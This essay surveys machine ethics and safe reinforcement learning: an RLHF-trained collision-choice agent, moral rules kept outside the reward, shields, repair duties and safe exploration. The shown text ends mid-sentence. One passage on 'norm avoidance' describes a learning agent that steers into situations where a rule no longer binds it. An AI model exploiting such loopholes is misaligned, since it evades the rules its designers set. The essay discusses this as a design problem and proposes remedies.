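Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, built a reward from such judgements. Their system takes over a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. It learns by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method best known from the training of chatbots. People compare pairs of outcomes and say which is more ethical, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores, the model assumes that a person prefers A with a probability of

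1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores for routes A and B mean that people are equally likely to choose either, and a lead of 2 for A means that 88% of comparisons should favour A. The lead therefore reflects how consistently people choose A rather than how much they care. If 88% of raters prefer the long route for the sake of the robot, and 88% prefer another route for the sake of a child, both routes get the same lead.

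The agent's total reward is 0.3 times a basic safety reward plus 0.7 times the learned score. The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. They compared the agent's choices with the answers from two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hurts the fewest pedestrians, which is staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The answer they call Kantian is always to stay on course, so they used it only to check that the software worked.

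The preferences came from two people, recruited from a college population, who had never studied these theories. After 2 million training steps, the agent gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on the reward from the environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a final test score and the second is a peak during training. (No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.)

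Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent faithfully learned a human moral bias. On their account, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and preferred harm through inaction to harm through action, a preference psychologists call omission bias. They write that the agent learned ethics as people practise it, and that its behaviour is "not an artifact of model failure".

### Moral bias or a missing swerve

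The reported figures suggest a simpler explanation. After training with human feedback, the agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of them. An agent that always swerved left would have scored 50% overall without learning anything.

If the 40 test scenarios have the same mix of answers as the full set, the agent got all 20 of the left-swerve scenarios wrong, and its 17 correct answers all came from the other 20. Staying on course is correct in only 12 of those, so at least five of its correct answers were swerves to the right. An agent that had learned to avoid intervening would have got most of the right-swerve scenarios wrong. This agent seems to have minimised casualties fairly well whenever the answer wasn't "left". The paper also reports that the agent departed from the utilitarian answer in about half of the scenarios, which is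 roughly what failing to swerve left would produce by itself.

Self-sacrifice does not explain the pattern well either. The utilitarian answer depends only on the pedestrians, so a swerve that endangered the passengers to spare pedestrians would count as correct. Perhaps the raters disliked left swerves because of something in the scenarios, such as oncoming traffic. Mbrice and colleagues could check this by counting how often the raters preferred each action, but they report no such count. They also say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, and that its scores stayed high while the agent's actual performance declined. With only two raters, this model failure is not surprising.

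The researchers could easily separate the two explanations by mirroring every scenario, so that whatever was on the left is now on the right, and running the trained agent again. If the agent had a moral bias, its choices would be mirrored too. If it still never swerved left, the fault would lie in the network or its training.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias by presenting each dilemma twice, so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one version, a car might be heading for two people and could swerve into one. In the other, it is heading for the one and could swerve into the two. Someone who says "stay on course" both times prefers inaction itself, whereas someone who spares the two both times is choosing an outcome. Lee and colleagues tested eight language models on 218 such pairs, and the share of pairs in which a model chose inaction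 both times ranged from 6% to 55%. Mbrice and colleagues do not describe such a test for their raters or their agent.

Other studies give their reading only partial support. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) found in two experiments with 1,638 people that participants regard staying in lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss. But the 34 participants in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025) showed no significant preference for staying in lane and a very strong one for saving more lives. They also preferred to sacrifice the car's passengers rather than pedestrians. Participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) generally found it more permissible to save two people than one. Two typical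 raters would therefore probably have approved of many of the swerves that save lives. The agent may have learned some human bias, but this experiment can't show that it did.

Biased feedback is still a reasonable worry, and replacing the raters with a language model could make the bias worse. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models favour inaction more strongly than people do. Their comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggests that the bias comes from fine-tuning a model to be a chatbot.

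### Copying people or following a theory

Even if the raters really had preferred inaction, it is a separate question whether the car should have learned that from them. Kim and Donaldson (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call a machine's values "mimetic" if the machine copies them from people and "anchored" if they rest on independent moral principles. They favour anchored values because, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) explain in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, something is not right just because most people do it or approve of it. Philosophers call inferring an "ought" from such facts the naturalistic fallacy. A designer can avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect what people value, but whole societies have condoned slavery, and under that premise their machines ought to have condoned it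 too.

One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest it might have learned to jostle if it had watched people on a crowded New York street. Its designers could prevent this by choosing which pedestrians it watches, but then its ethics would come from the designers' own principles, which they should state and defend. Wu and Lin built in their principles more directly, by writing the rules for their simulated people.

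Those who want machines to learn from people can answer that using an ethical theory also depends on human judgment, because someone has to choose the theory. In the experiment by Mbrice and colleagues, the two theories give different answers in 140 of the 200 scenarios. The score of 42.5% measures disagreement with one theory, while the other counts every swerve as a mistake. That second theory is Kant's, reduced to "always stay on course", a summary few Kantians would accept, so labels can misrepresent the theory they are based on. There is also a democratic argument for learning from people, since the car's decisions affect everyone on the road. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, quotes the view that a machine's ethical decisions in a given context should be based on the decisions people make in that context. Rigley and colleagues offer designers a third source of priorities,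 the models that specialists already use, but those also leave some of the values undecided.

The choice of moral theory may matter less in everyday driving than in these dilemmas. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge ordinary situations, such as a parent who is late for school and reaches a yellow light. The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to their ratings.

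However, the ratings depended heavily on how the researchers presented the story. Ethicists who watched a video rated drivers who obeyed the traffic rule higher than those who broke it, by 4.94 to 3.28 on a ten-point scale. Those who read the same story as text rated the rule-breakers higher, by 5.17 to 3.79. The driver's character had the largest effect overall, so a reward model trained on such ratings might learn to judge character instead of driving. In experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), people's views on what the car should do also differed strongly depending on whether they imagined themselves as passengers, pedestrians or observers. Anyone who wants a machine to do what people prefer therefore has to specify which people, what position they imagine themselves in,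 and how the situation is presented to them.

Human feedback is probably the wrong tool when the aim is to follow a particular theory, a question Mbrice and colleagues raise. A designer who has already chosen to minimise casualties can write that into the reward, as the 90.3% figure suggests. Feedback is more useful for things nobody has written down, such as how much room to leave a nervous pedestrian. Varys and colleagues make roughly this division, putting the duty to give way in the rules and learning acceleration from the data.

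Kim and colleagues instead use moral principles to state the conditions an action has to meet, and observation of people to establish whether it meets them. One of their principles is respect for autonomy, which might forbid sending the robot with two routes past bystanders who have not accepted the risk. The designer would then have to find out whether they have accepted it, because that cannot be deduced from a theory.

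## Keeping moral rules outside the reward

Some engineers build navigating machines that treat moral principles as conditions on what the machine may do. The reward measures only progress on the task, while a separate component holds the moral rules and determines which actions or policies the machine can use.

The practical argument for keeping moral rules outside the reward is that other people can read a written rule, check whether the machine obeys it, and change it without retraining the machine. Anyone can also read a penalty of 200, but only someone who knows the routes and their risks can predict from it what the machine will do. The moral argument is that a duty is not a quantity to trade against time.

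Lopez-Miguel (2023), in *Stop at red?*, gives an example of trading safety against travel time. A self-driving car on a 50-minute journey meets a light that will stay red for a minute, and compares the expected value of stopping with that of driving on. The formula values a journey at one divided by its duration, so an accident, counted as an infinitely long journey, is worth zero rather than a negative amount. As a result, the car drives on whenever the chance of an accident is below about 2%. Lopez-Miguel therefore adds a term for injuries, with a weight that makes the car stop unless the risk is below five in a million.

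A car that weighs time saved against risk will run a red light when the road is empty enough. Lopez-Miguel points out that traffic lights work because most drivers obey them, and that if every car made this calculation, crossing on green would no longer be safe. A designer could add a penalty for weakening the rule, but it is hard to see how anyone would estimate it for one car at one light. If stopping at red is a fixed rule outside the reward, the car stops without needing that estimate.

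### A moral principle that restricts the policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate the task from the ethics completely. Their planner has to

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the value of a policy π for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the moral principle permits that policy. The principle applies to the whole policy, so a car can choose a permitted route from the start instead of meeting a forbidden road halfway.

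They wrote simplified principles based on three ethical theories. Under divine command theory, the policy must never risk entering a state on a forbidden list. Under prima facie duties, which can conflict, each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. Under virtue ethics, the car may take an action only if a moral exemplar has taken it in the same state.

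The "price of morality" is the loss in task value from following a moral principle, measured as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the principle and the value of the best policy the principle permits. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) explain in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* that they chose the largest difference because an average could hide a few badly affected states.

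In the tests, a simulated car crosses a city by streets, county roads and highways. It drives at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and a road has heavy pedestrian traffic with a probability of 20%. The reward counts only time, so the price is roughly the extra travel time:

| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
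| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Drive like cautious exemplars | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

The second and fifth rows are identical, although they come from different ethical theories, because both end up requiring the same speeds. On the trip whose routes the paper shows, only the last principle changed the car's route. Under the others, it kept to the shortest one and drove more slowly. (By the paper's own definition, adding exemplars can only permit more actions, so the last setting presumably keeps only the cautious drives that also avoid those places.)

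With a tolerance, the principle limits expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. When the tolerance was 9, the car sometimes exceeded the speed limit on its first road, much as the two-route robot takes the short route one trip in nine. A machine can still trade off a duty kept in a separate component if that component allows a tolerance.

The task reward lost by following a principle also depends on what the designer includes in that reward. If a principle forbids the short route, the two-route robot loses 6 when the reward counts only steps, and 1.5 when it also includes a penalty of 100 for losing the machine. With a penalty of 200, the robot loses nothing, because it would have taken the long route anyway.

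Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether their method is easier to use. Seven experts in planning and robotics had to make a car obey a set of speed rules, once by changing the reward and once by filling in the duties and the tolerance. With the duties, every expert produced the best permitted policy, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies either broke the rules or were needlessly slow. The sample was small, and one of the rules allowed at most one violation "in expectation", which the experts could write directly as a tolerance but not as a reward.

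### How a shield works on a route

A shield checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Suppose the only danger on the robot's short route is a ledge at the fourth step, and the rule forbids any step with more than a 1% chance of losing the robot. The robot ranks its possible actions by expected return. At the ledge, the shield estimates the risk of each action and removes the step forward because its risk is above the limit. The robot then takes the highest-ranked action that remains.

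By then the robot has walked three steps. If it goes back and takes the long route, it walks 18 steps instead of 12. The problem is worse for a car that cannot stop at once, because a shield that checks only the next moment may act too late for braking to help. A shield that looked four steps ahead would block the turn at the fork, but it would need a model of what happens over those four steps. Svegliato and colleagues make the same criticism of "ethical governors", which evaluate only the machine's immediate action.

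### Agents that learned without their filter

If the robot learned its policy without the shield, it still ranks the short route highest, so it may endlessly turn round and walk to the ledge again instead of going back.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns that a road is private only when it arrives there and has to find another way. Neufeld measured the effect in a small version of Pac-Man, where eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points and the rules forbid it. A filter called the normative supervisor translates the situation and the rules into logic, and a theorem prover works out which actions comply. During training, the same prover can also decide when the agent receives a penalty, which Neufeld keeps in a separate reward function. Each version of the agent played 1,000 test games:

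| Training | Filter during the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The agent complied perfectly when it used the filter alone, but it played badly. Penalties alone made it a good player, though it still ate some ghosts. With both, it won most often and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, which it ran into just as the ghost became edible.

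These results weaken the claim that a designer can change a rule without retraining. The filter enforces a new rule at once, but an agent that learned under the old rules is then in the same position as the agent in the second row and will need more training to become competent again. A planner that calculates a new route at every step does not have this problem.

### Reasons that a moral judge can correct

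In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) lets the moral component learn too. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can push someone off by moving into them. Its moral rules link facts to duties, so a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. When the agent neglects a duty, a moral judge tells it which duty it missed and why, and the agent adds the rule. The judge can also teach it which reason takes priority when two conflict.

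When the agent has a duty to rescue, a neural network trained for rescues takes over from the one trained for deliveries. When it has a duty not to push, a shield blocks moves that a third network rates as too likely to push someone.

In the main test, the judge taught the agent that the duty to rescue people takes priority over the duty not to push them. The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 runs. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same number in which the two duties conflicted.

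Dargasz compared this with an agent trained on a weighted reward from the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. That agent also delivered every package, rescued someone in all 874 runs where a rescue was needed, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and waited there.

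The weighted agent got better results. Dargasz argues in defence that the judge was assumed not to know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone off, and that putting rescue first is reasonable without that knowledge. The weighted agent's advantage also came from the fixed timing of one map. But a strict order of reasons cannot express "wait if there is time", so the judge would have to teach a further rule about time, and the agent would have to be able to estimate how much time there is.

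The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules. An earlier paper on the same design, *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), proposed using a program because human judges might contradict themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can learn a consistent set of rules from corrections, but not whether people could supply such a set.

Rewards also re-enter indirectly, because the networks that carry out the duties learn from ordinary rewards. The judge treated any move on the bridge with a person present as a violation, but the network had learned only not to push. The judge required the agent to rescue whoever fell in first, but the agent went to the nearest person. In both cases the agent had the right rule but did not follow it, and more training in moral reasoning would not have helped.

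Dargasz also encountered the problem of a filter that the agent had not known about during training. On a map with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person, an agent trained without the shield kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and made none of 1,000 deliveries. After training with the shield active, it used the other bridge and made all 1,000.

### Checking a learned policy against a duty

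A designer can instead write the duty in formal logic and test the finished policy before the machine sets out. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) applies this method to a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind, which sends 30% of its moves in the wrong direction. The reward favours the quickest route, which passes over a playground. The duty is to avoid the playground with at least 75% probability.

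The checking program finds the best policy for the reward, removes every action the policy would not take, and calculates the probability of avoiding the playground with the actions that remain. If the policy does not fulfill the duty, another program calculates how small changes to the policy would affect the chance of fulfilling the duty and the expected reward. It makes changes that improve compliance until the duty is met, then changes that improve the reward.

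The original policy had an expected reward of 142 and flew over the playground almost every time. The adjusted policy avoided the playground about 75% of the time, with an expected reward of almost 120. A different adjustment, which always weighted both aims equally, avoided it nearly every time, with an expected reward of just under 110. The first adjustment therefore earned about 10 points more by flying over the playground on about one trip in four, which the duty permitted. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose 75% for the demonstration and say that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis.

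With a probability threshold, this duty closely resembles a risk limit, but the logic can also express conditional permissions, such as allowing the drone to cross the playground only if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The best policy that used this permission had an expected reward below 40, because it had no memory and could not switch to the fast route after the inspection.

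The source of the duty is also debatable. In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best policy guarantees, so its duties follow from a reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat the duty as coming from a second reward that nobody has written down. They admit a circularity. If no step-by-step reward can express the duty, the designer needs a logical rule to determine which outcomes are best, but the reward was meant to supply that rule.

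Their algorithm starts from a policy that already fulfils the duty and considers only changes that keep it fulfilled. It stops when no single permitted change improves the reward, which may happen before it finds the best compliant policy. This happened on a six-location map where a robot had to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Adding random changes helped, but the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Some of the reward lost when a machine follows a rule may therefore result from a poor search rather than from the rule.

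### What to do once a rule has been broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only after someone violates another duty. A driver must stop at a red light, but a driver who fails to stop must still clear the junction carefully. Laws contain many such duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act, which applies when a high-risk AI system does not meet its requirements.

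A fixed penalty handles these duties badly. Suppose a car loses 10 points for running a red light, 5 for the delay if it stops, and 1 for the delay if it crosses slowly. If it can stop, it does, because it loses 5 instead of 10. If it detects the light too late to stop, it loses 11 by crossing slowly and 10 by crossing at full speed. It therefore crosses at full speed, because the penalty for running the light is the same at both speeds and only the delay differs.

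Neufeld shows that a logical rule can produce the same fault. If the agent can take only one action at a time, a duty to stop forbids every other action, including the careful crossing. In Neufeld's system, this prohibition overrides the repair duty, so the agent receives the same penalty whether it crosses carefully or carelessly.

A designer can raise the penalty for the fast crossing to 20, and the car will then cross slowly. But if the designer instead lowers the penalty for the slow crossing to 3, crossing slowly reduces the reward by only 4 in total. Stopping reduces it by 5, so the car will run every red light slowly. Graded penalties can work, as Neufeld also suggests, but each one has to be set in relation to all the others.

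A logic built for such duties avoids this balancing by listing them in order. The agent must stay out of the forbidden area, and if it is inside, it must leave. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube may enter the centre cell only after visiting a check-in cell, which turns a sign green. The arm uses a learned model to predict the result of each push and discards any push that would break a rule.

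In one experiment, the researchers added a rule midway through each run that cancelled the permission and ordered the cube back to its start. The cube was in the centre cell then in 152 of 400 runs, usually with a permission that had just expired. Under the repair duty, it left by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs (75%). The cube eventually returned to its start in 82% of all runs. The planner needed no retraining because it makes a new plan after every push.

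Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check in advance whether a drone would fulfil a repair duty. The drone ought to reach a checkpoint, but if the wind blows it towards a playground, it ought to return to the start and try again. They place the drone in the wrong position and confirm that its policy would do this with the required probability.

### When rules conflict

Written rules can conflict. Neufeld's example is a parent who must obey the speed limit but also get a dying child to hospital. The usual answer is to state which rule has priority. When no action complies, the normative supervisor picks the one that violates the least. This requires a way to measure violations, which reintroduces a trade-off between harms in those cases. Svegliato and colleagues' planner instead reports that no permitted policy exists and leaves the developer to reconsider the task or the principle.

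Waldner and colleagues resolve one conflict by stopping the arm. When a cube had entered the centre without permission, the sign turned red and the arm froze, so the law-abiding version completed only 66% of its tasks. Stopping is safe for an arm with a cube but not for a drone in the air or a car on a railway crossing.

Exceptions also give a learning agent an incentive to steer into situations where a rule no longer binds it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses this as "norm avoidance". For example, a delivery robot that may use the pavement when the road is blocked could learn to seek out blocked roads. The proposed remedy is to record whether the agent itself caused the exception, and to hold it responsible if it did. Neufeld makes a similar distinction between the parent, who did not cause the emergency and deserves no penalty, and an agent whose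 own choices led to the conflict, which might deserve one.

### Dangers and meanings that the rule leaves out

A filter protects people only from the dangers its model includes. Nashed and colleagues note that a duty to stay in lane protects the driver and other motorists, but may neglect cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers. Even a complete list of rules does not help if the machine misjudges where things are.

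Waldner and colleagues measured that effect. In the main experiment, the cube stayed completely out of the forbidden cell in 64.7% of runs, compared with about 11% for an arm that ignored the rules. With perfect knowledge of the cube's position, the figure was 93%. The average error in predicting the cube's position was 3.1 centimetres, on cells 13 centimetres wide, which was often large enough to turn a legal push into an illegal one. The errors also triggered the repair duty by mistake. In 68 of the 129 cases where the duty applied, the cube was not in the forbidden cell.

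The simplest remedy is a safety margin. When the planner treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the arm completed more tasks. The system also logs every decision with the rule it applied and the facts it assumed. Engineers can use these logs to see whether a violation came from a bad rule or a bad estimate of the cube's position, which they could not tell from a single reward.

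The same experiment also tested an agent that was penalized for each violation. It could break a rule if doing so moved the cube more than about half a cell closer to the goal per violation. It completed 96% of its tasks but stayed out of the forbidden cell in only 45% of runs. The researchers report results for only one penalty size, and a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Someone also has to decide what the words of a rule mean. "Keep the cube out of the centre cell" could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs both ways, and compliance was 94.8% for the midpoint and 65.5% for the whole cube. A legislator would probably not think to specify which was meant, and an engineer might choose one without telling anyone. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing every rule with the exact measurement its drafters intended.

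## Caution while learning and caution once trained

A filter can prevent an agent's first accident, but an agent that learns from a penalty usually has to cause harm before it learns to avoid it. With L at 200, the best policy for the two-route robot is the long route, and an agent that knows nothing about the risks can discover this only by losing robots. The long route is better by only 3 per trip on average, while each loss subtracts 200, so the difference takes many trips to detect. If the agent tries both routes equally often, it needs about 930 trips on each before the difference reaches twice its standard error. It loses about 51 robots in those 1,860 trips, compared with about 9 if it took the long route every time.

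A designer who cares only about the final policy can accept the loss of the 51 robots during training. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tolerate poor performance while an agent learns, but they want the safety limit to hold in every training run. An agent can meet that demand only if it starts with some knowledge of the danger, which someone has to supply.

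### Q-learning and SARSA beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard textbook problem about caution during learning. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. *learn cw Script* (Weatherwax, 2007), a program that reproduces the experiment, uses the same grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. An ordinary move earns a reward of −1. A step off the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Rewards are not discounted, and moves are deterministic. To explore, the agent picks one of the four moves at random 10% of the time, and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimated return.

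The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. A path one row up takes 15, and one along the top row takes 17. At each edge cell, the exploring agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off by accident, because a quarter of its random moves go over the edge. Over the ten cells, the chance of falling adds up to about 22%.

Q-learning and a similar algorithm, SARSA, learn different paths here. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and update it after every move:

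- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]
- SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state and α the learning rate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state. SARSA uses the value of a′, the action the agent takes there, even if it chose that action at random.

This example assumes that both algorithms already have the correct values for an agent that never explores. In an edge cell 10 moves from the goal, going right is worth −10, going up or left is worth −12, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for starting again). Q-learning values the cell by its best move, at −10. SARSA averages over the moves the agent makes, which gives 0.925 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−12 − 12 − 113), or about −12.7. The cell above is 11 moves from the goal, and no single move from it leads off the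 cliff. Q-learning values it at −11 and SARSA at about −11.1, so Q-learning favours the edge and SARSA favours the row above.

In the textbook experiment of 500 runs, Q-learning learned the path along the edge and sometimes fell off. SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per run during training, but Q-learning's path is better for an agent that no longer explores.

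The difference shrinks as the agent explores less. At an exploration rate of 1%, SARSA's average for the edge cell rises to about −10.3, close to Q-learning's −10. The small risks at the ten edge cells still add up, so the 15-move path remains better for the exploring agent until the rate falls below about 0.75%. With no exploration, the agent never falls, and the edge path is best under both rules.

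A textbook section, *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, gives a second example in which the best first move changes with the exploration rate. At a rate of 20%, SARSA assigns a value of 9.27 to going right and 7.90 to going up. At 10%, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so going up becomes the better choice. Under Q-learning, going up is better whatever the exploration rate. The section recommends SARSA for an agent that explores in the real world, and Q-learning for one that trains elsewhere and then stops exploring.

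SARSA's caution is thus a response to the agent's own random moves, and it is unnecessary once those moves stop. Training without randomness that the machine will later face is more dangerous. If a rover's wheels slip but its simulator leaves out the slipping, Q-learning will send the rover along the edge of a real cliff. SARSA also doesn't prevent the first fall, because under both algorithms the agent learns about the cliff by stepping off it.

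### Bonuses that keep an agent near danger

Exploring by random moves is slow, so many designers add a bonus for novelty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual combined reward as the task reward plus η times the bonus, where η can shrink over time. A bonus that persists can bias the final policy.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) measures the novelty of a state as minus the logarithm of its share of past visits. The same measure can be applied to the two-route robot's whole routes, with η at 1 and L at 200. The short route is worse by 3 before the novelty bonus, but the bonus makes up for that when the robot has taken this route on fewer than about 4.7% of past trips. The robot therefore returns to the dangerous route on about one trip in 21, however well it knows the danger.

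Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected every reward it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) suggests a similar reason for this "dancing with skulls". Dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and may keep looking new.

Mantiuk and Zhou's team tested several such bonuses on a grid with lava, which ends the run, and ice, on which the agent slides unpredictably. The agent could reach a large open area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route. An agent rewarded for information, meaning improvements in its predictions, discovered the most cells but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for "empowerment", the degree of control it has over what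 happens next, stayed where it started and never died. When the team added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per discovery than the agent rewarded only for information. The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to learn from images.

Unfamiliarity can also serve as a warning. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the system compares what its model predicted with what happened. A large error lowers the threshold for a safety intervention instead of earning a bonus, so the car becomes more cautious where its model is poor.

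### Expanding the area known to be safe

In safe exploration, the agent starts in places that people already know to be safe and moves outwards only as far as its measurements justify. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply this idea to a planetary rover. They give each cell of a map a safety value, which has to stay above a threshold. The rover takes imperfect measurements as it drives and keeps a lower bound on the value of each cell. It accepts a new cell s if some cell s′ that it already accepts satisfies

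lower bound at s′ − K × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ threshold

where K is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.

In the Mars test, the safety value is minus the tangent of the slope, and the limit is 29 degrees, so the threshold is about −0.554. Suppose K is 0.08 per cell and the rover has established that a cell slopes by at most 20 degrees, which gives a lower bound of −0.364. The value could be as low as −0.524 two cells away, which is still above the threshold, but three cells away it could be −0.604, which is below it. The rover may therefore accept cells up to two cells away, and has to take new measurements before it goes further.

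The rover must also be able to reach the new cell and get back through safe ones. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward can express this rule on every map, but here the planner checks it directly. The rover first visits the cells on the border of the safe area where it is least certain, and starts collecting reward only when little uncertainty remains. Murali and colleagues prove that the rover stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, and they set δ at 5%.

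The algorithm was tested in simulation against an earlier one of the same kind that needs far more computation. The test used a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, measured from orbit, with about a sixth of the cells too steep. The new algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for the older one. It never entered an unsafe cell, while the older one did so once, but a difference of one violation is too small to show which is safer.

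Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as the older one, 1,979 against 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of cells. If 674 is correct, the new algorithm can have found at most about twice as many.

The proof assumes that the designer knows K and that the rover always moves exactly as commanded. But rovers on loose ground slip and sink. Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026) note in *Explore Where It Matters* that NASA's Spirit rover ended its mission stuck in weak soil, a danger that a slope limit does not account for.

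### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues let the agent learn what its actions do, but they assume it already has a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost in each run. Before every action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

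Suppose the two-route robot has a 1% limit on risk and pessimistically estimates the long route's risk at 0.8%. It can then take up to 0.2 percentage points of risk to learn about other places before it must settle for the long route.

The agent can try more dangerous behaviour inside its learned model of the world, where accidents do no damage. A run in the model ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives the reward that policy could still have collected. This rewards the agent for finding better behaviour that stays within the limit. SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain. On the real machine, the cautious policy takes over before this bonus can lead the agent into danger, so the agent can explore safely if the bonus does not affect when that happens.

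The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER started with a cautious policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled its reward and met the safety limit throughout training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports safe learning on real robots. Its agent must respect the limit in each of several plausible models of the world and needs no separate exploration bonus.

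SOOPER's guarantee covers the expected cost of a run, so it does not rule out a rare disaster. It also depends on the cautious policy being safe in the real world, which Wendl and colleagues assume. A designer who took the policy from a poor simulator could not rely on that assumption.

### Filtering actions and adjusting the reward together

An agent can also learn from accidents that a filter has prevented. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is safe. For a robot among obstacles, h is the distance to the nearest one. The filter permits a velocity only if

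rate of change of h ≥ −αh

so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. With α at 1 per second, it may approach a wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only half a metre per second from half a metre away. If the agent proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted velocity. The reward then falls according to how badly the proposal broke the condition and how much the filter had to change it. The agent is penalised for an accident that never happened, which answers the complaint that penalties teach too late. The designer does have to know in advance what h is.

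Yang and colleagues trained agents to cross a simulated area with obstacles, using the filter, the extra reward term, both or neither. They tested each in more than 1,000 random layouts. The success rates were:

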